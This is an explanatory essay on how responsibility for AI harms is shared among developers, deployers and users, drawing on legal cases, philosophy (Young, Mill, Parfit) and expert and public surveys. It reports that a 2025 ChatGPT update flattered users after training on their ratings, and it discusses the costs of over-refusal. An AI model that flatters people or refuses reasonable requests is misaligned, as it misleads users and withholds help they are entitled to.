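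Pricing harm in dollars can also undervalue some people. If compensation depends on lost earnings, injuring a surgeon counts for more than injuring a pensioner. In 1973 Ford staff compared the costs and benefits of an $11-per-vehicle change that would reduce fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. They valued each of the 180 deaths it would prevent at $200,000, a figure from government regulators, and added the cost of burns and destroyed vehicles. The benefits came to $49.5 million, well below the $137 million cost. At $700,000 per death, the benefits would have exceeded the cost.

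Taking care is also harder for some people than for others. A nurse may check a dose in a minute, while a frightened patient reading in a second language may need an hour, and someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to check it at all. The law usually expects users to behave like reasonable adults, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers knows that many of them are children, ill or distressed.

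The table's figures for checking also hold only if users actually check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never clicked on a source, so a developer should not count on the full $30 million in prevented losses. It should plan for what its customers do, even if its terms of use require more. Users can reasonably rely on safeguards only if they know those safeguards exist.

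### Applying the five questions

The cases below show how much the answers can differ.

| User | Knew the risk? | Could control it? | Cost of care | Who was harmed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who files invented citations | Yes, or should have | Yes | A minute or two per citation | Client and court | No |
| Man who asks Grok to undress a colleague | Yes | Yes | None | The colleague | Yes |
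| Tesla driver who reached for his phone | Yes, but overestimated the car | Yes, until the last seconds | Constant attention | Two bystanders | No |
| Patient who halved his epilepsy tablets | Partly | Partly | A phone call | Himself and a cyclist | No |

The lawyer and the Grok user are clearly responsible, but only the Grok user deserves blame for deliberate wrongdoing. The Tesla driver also deserves blame, because he put other people in danger and knew he had to watch the road. The jury in the Benavides case assigned him most of the fault but still held Tesla partly responsible, which fits the test well. The patient deserves some blame, but less than the driver.

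Adam Raine would deserve little or no blame, even if OpenAI is right that he broke its terms. He was 16 and suicidal, and could hardly have been expected to judge what months of conversation might do to him. But this does not prove his parents' case, because a jury could clear him of blame and still decide that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

### What a focus on individual users leaves out

If we ask whether the user behaved well, we can overlook people who never used the product, such as the cyclist or the colleague in the photograph. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert gives the example of a bank that uses a biased AI system. The bank takes some risk, but the people it wrongly denies loans suffer much more. Teaching the bank's customers about AI would do little to protect them, because the bank is the user.

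Some harms only appear when many people each do something that seems harmless. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an imperceptible amount. Together they cause agony. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a much milder case with AI. They gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories as more creative on average, but the stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, so more careful use would not have restored the variety. The developer could restore some of it by making the model's suggestions vary more.

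Users do not choose how a model behaves, even when their reactions help to train it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had limited flattery. People had rated individual answers honestly, without asking for a chatbot that praised bad ideas. Only OpenAI could see the combined effect of their ratings and withdraw the update.

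Defaults and features that keep people talking raise a similar problem. A user can end a long conversation, but the company decides whether the chatbot encourages another message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes adding reminders to take breaks and automatically sending sensitive conversations to safer models. The reminders work only if people act on them, while the automatic switch also protects someone who is too upset to stop.

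### Rare for each user, predictable for the company

A risk that looks negligible to a user can look certain to the developer. In the invented example, someone who asks ten questions about medicines in a month has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming to harm, while the developer should expect about 1,000 harms a month. If the harms occur independently, the monthly total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 months out of 20. The developer cannot know who will be harmed, but it can predict the number almost as well as an insurer predicts car crashes.

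OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent allows a similar calculation with newer user counts. In February 2026 the company reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026)), and in September it referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026)). Applying the 2025 rate to these totals gives:

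0.0015 × 900 million = 1.35 million people a week

0.0015 × 1.2 billion = 1.8 million people a week

These are rough estimates, because the rate is four months older than the first total and eleven months older than the second. The rate may have changed as new people joined, and the September total may include users of OpenAI's other products. OpenAI warned that better measurement could change its estimate considerably, and that its software inevitably flags some people who are not in danger. Even at half the 2025 rate, the larger total would mean 900,000 people a week.

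The figures count people who show signs of possible danger. They don't show how many attempt suicide, or whether ChatGPT makes anyone's condition worse, since people in distress also use telephones and libraries. Even so, small percentages matter at this scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With hundreds of millions of users, that "can be quite a few people," said Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco (Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*).

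Developers can also act on this scale. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 safeguards and model update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. In a test of difficult conversations on these subjects, 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Users did not have to find a setting or read a warning to benefit. The standards are OpenAI's own, though, and the clinicians who helped rate replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures show an improvement by that measure, but not how many people it kept from harm.

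### Responsibility without blame

Even when users are not to blame for a harm, they may have a duty to help prevent the next one. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy buys a car to reach her job from a cheaper neighbourhood, then finds she cannot afford the deposit on a new flat. Nobody has cheated her or broken the law, but she faces homelessness because landlords, buyers, employers and planners have each pursued reasonable aims under the existing rules.

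Young called such cases *structural injustice*, and thought that looking for a culprit was a poor way to explain them. She proposed that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and people can meet it only by acting together. Shoppers who buy shirts made in a sweatshop are not guilty of mistreating the workers, but they should join others in pressing companies and governments to improve conditions.

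People do not all owe the same effort. Young suggested considering how much power each person has over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and how easily they can act with others. AI developers have by far the most power and earn money from the product. Users benefit too, so they have some reason to report dangerous answers and support better rules. Schools, hospitals and trade unions may be able to do more than individuals because they can negotiate with a company on behalf of thousands of people.

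Companies could misuse this idea by calling AI safety everybody's responsibility and then sending users a list of tips. Young's account gives little support for this. She reserved blame and liability for cases where somebody had done an identifiable wrong, so a developer that ignored a known defect could not avoid them by citing its users' shared responsibility. She also wanted people to act together to change the rules, and telling each user to check the AI's answers on his own would not achieve that.

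In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that it seems strange never to blame someone who has a duty to help and fails to do so year after year. She is right that a duty is very weak if nobody can criticise you for neglecting it. But most individual users have so little influence over AI companies that any blame should be light. An organisation that could have changed a contract and never tried deserves much more blame.

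### Freedom, privacy and carelessness

Adults who value their freedom may object that companies should warn them and then leave them alone. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, and he knows it, he should be free to cross.

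Most chatbot answers are like the dangerous bridge, so Mill's argument favours warnings over refusals. But he had in mind a warning about one particular bridge, whereas ChatGPT puts the same notice under every answer, whether or not that answer is risky. Mill also made exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly. His view is consistent with a filter for wrong doses or a safer response to a suicidal teenager, but not with a refusal to discuss drugs with an informed adult.

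Excessive caution also harms users. In the invented example, the filter costs $5 million and saves $25 million, a net gain of $20 million. If each harmless answer it blocks costs someone $2 in time and frustration, blocking 10 million, a tenth of the total, would cancel that gain. Developers should therefore measure how many reasonable questions they refuse as well as how many harms they prevent. If a filter blocks too much, the better remedy is usually to make it more accurate.

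Privacy is harder to protect, because a search for the few dangerous conversations also flags many harmless ones. Companies can limit the loss of privacy by having software adjust the reply when the evidence is weak, for example by adding a helpline number, and having people review conversations only when the evidence is much stronger.

Making developers responsible could also encourage users to be careless. This is a real problem when users can pass their losses on to others, as a lawyer can to a client. The problem is smaller for physical injuries, since few people would risk an overdose for the chance of compensation. Comparative fault already partly addresses it by reducing the compensation a careless user can recover.

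A more difficult problem is that people relax as a product improves, even if they gain nothing by it. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 5% of answers mislead them. If the developer cuts errors to 8% but users relax and catch only a fifth of them, 6.4% of answers mislead users and everyone is worse off. If the developer cuts errors to 1%, users are better off even if they stop checking. Small improvements are therefore dangerous when they are heavily advertised. It would be absurd to withhold safeguards to keep people alert, so the remedy is to test the product with ordinary users and advertise it honestly.

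### Safety depends on context

Some critics doubt that a developer can make a model safe at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that a model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones (AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*). A phishing email may contain only an ordinary request to open a link before a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. The model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. It also lacks the information to determine whether a question is part of a student's homework.

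This is a good reason to hold the sender of a phishing email responsible. He knows what the link does, intends the harm and could easily avoid causing it. But rather than leave safety to users, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse, such as filters that scan incoming email, to be placed where attackers use the output. They also recommend that companies hosting models monitor and report misuse, and think that developers should bear some of the cost to society because they profit from the beneficial uses.

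Their argument is also narrower than its title suggests, since it is mainly about misuse. They exclude cases where people rely too much on faulty medical or legal advice, and say it makes sense to study the model itself in those cases. They also make an exception for child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first made another exception for nonconsensual sexual images, then corrected themselves because a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudity worthwhile, because it inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would.

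*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. That seems right. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a related argument that AI is one component of a larger system, and urged people to build safe systems rather than wait for safe AI (Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety category error* (2026)).

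Deployers often have more of the relevant context than users do, which is a reason to give them more of the responsibility. A pharmacy chain knows that people will ask its app about their tablets, and it can connect them to a pharmacist. The developer may know nothing about those patients, while each patient knows only his own case. But a developer can gain context over time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is easier to detect misuse by looking back over hundreds of requests from one account than by judging each request as it arrives. That method is also more intrusive, so improving safety this way may reduce privacy.

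### What experts and the public think

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed the main responsibility on developers and governments. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable groups for nearly all of the 24 risks they rated. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and after each round the experts could read one another's reasons and change their ratings. One expert compared AI with social media, where individuals are responsible for spreading false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

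A few experts disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than their customers for stabbings, manufacturers would sell only blunt knives and criminals would use clubs instead. The comparison works for a deliberate attacker with a general-purpose tool, but less well for a patient who has received bad advice from AI, because knives don't give advice. Another expert considered users primarily responsible for keeping control of their own decisions and wanted them to think critically before delegating a task to AI.

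The study measured opinions about responsibility in general, without separating who could act from who ought to. Its "users" could be organisations as well as individuals. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company. The discussion describes users as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks, although the experts rated it as moderate at most. The researchers acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may accept it. They suggest leaving the main duties with developers and governments, and treating everyone else's efforts as additional protection.

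The public's answers about who should be responsible depend partly on how the question is asked. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* let people name anyone, and about three in ten wanted several groups to share responsibility. Few named end users, and fewer still (7.1%) named the general public, for example to pressure companies and governments. People who did not mention users may still have thought that users had duties. The sample was also unusual, because 93% already used generative AI.

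In an earlier American survey that the researchers cite, participants instead assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to companies. Together, the two surveys suggest that people assign users some responsibility but have no settled view of how much.

People may also judge responsibility by the failures they can see. In the 2025 survey, respondents often mentioned false or poor answers, but rarely mentioned how companies collect training data or explain a model's limits. Several who wanted users to take more care also wanted companies to disclose the risks and wanted schools to teach people about them.
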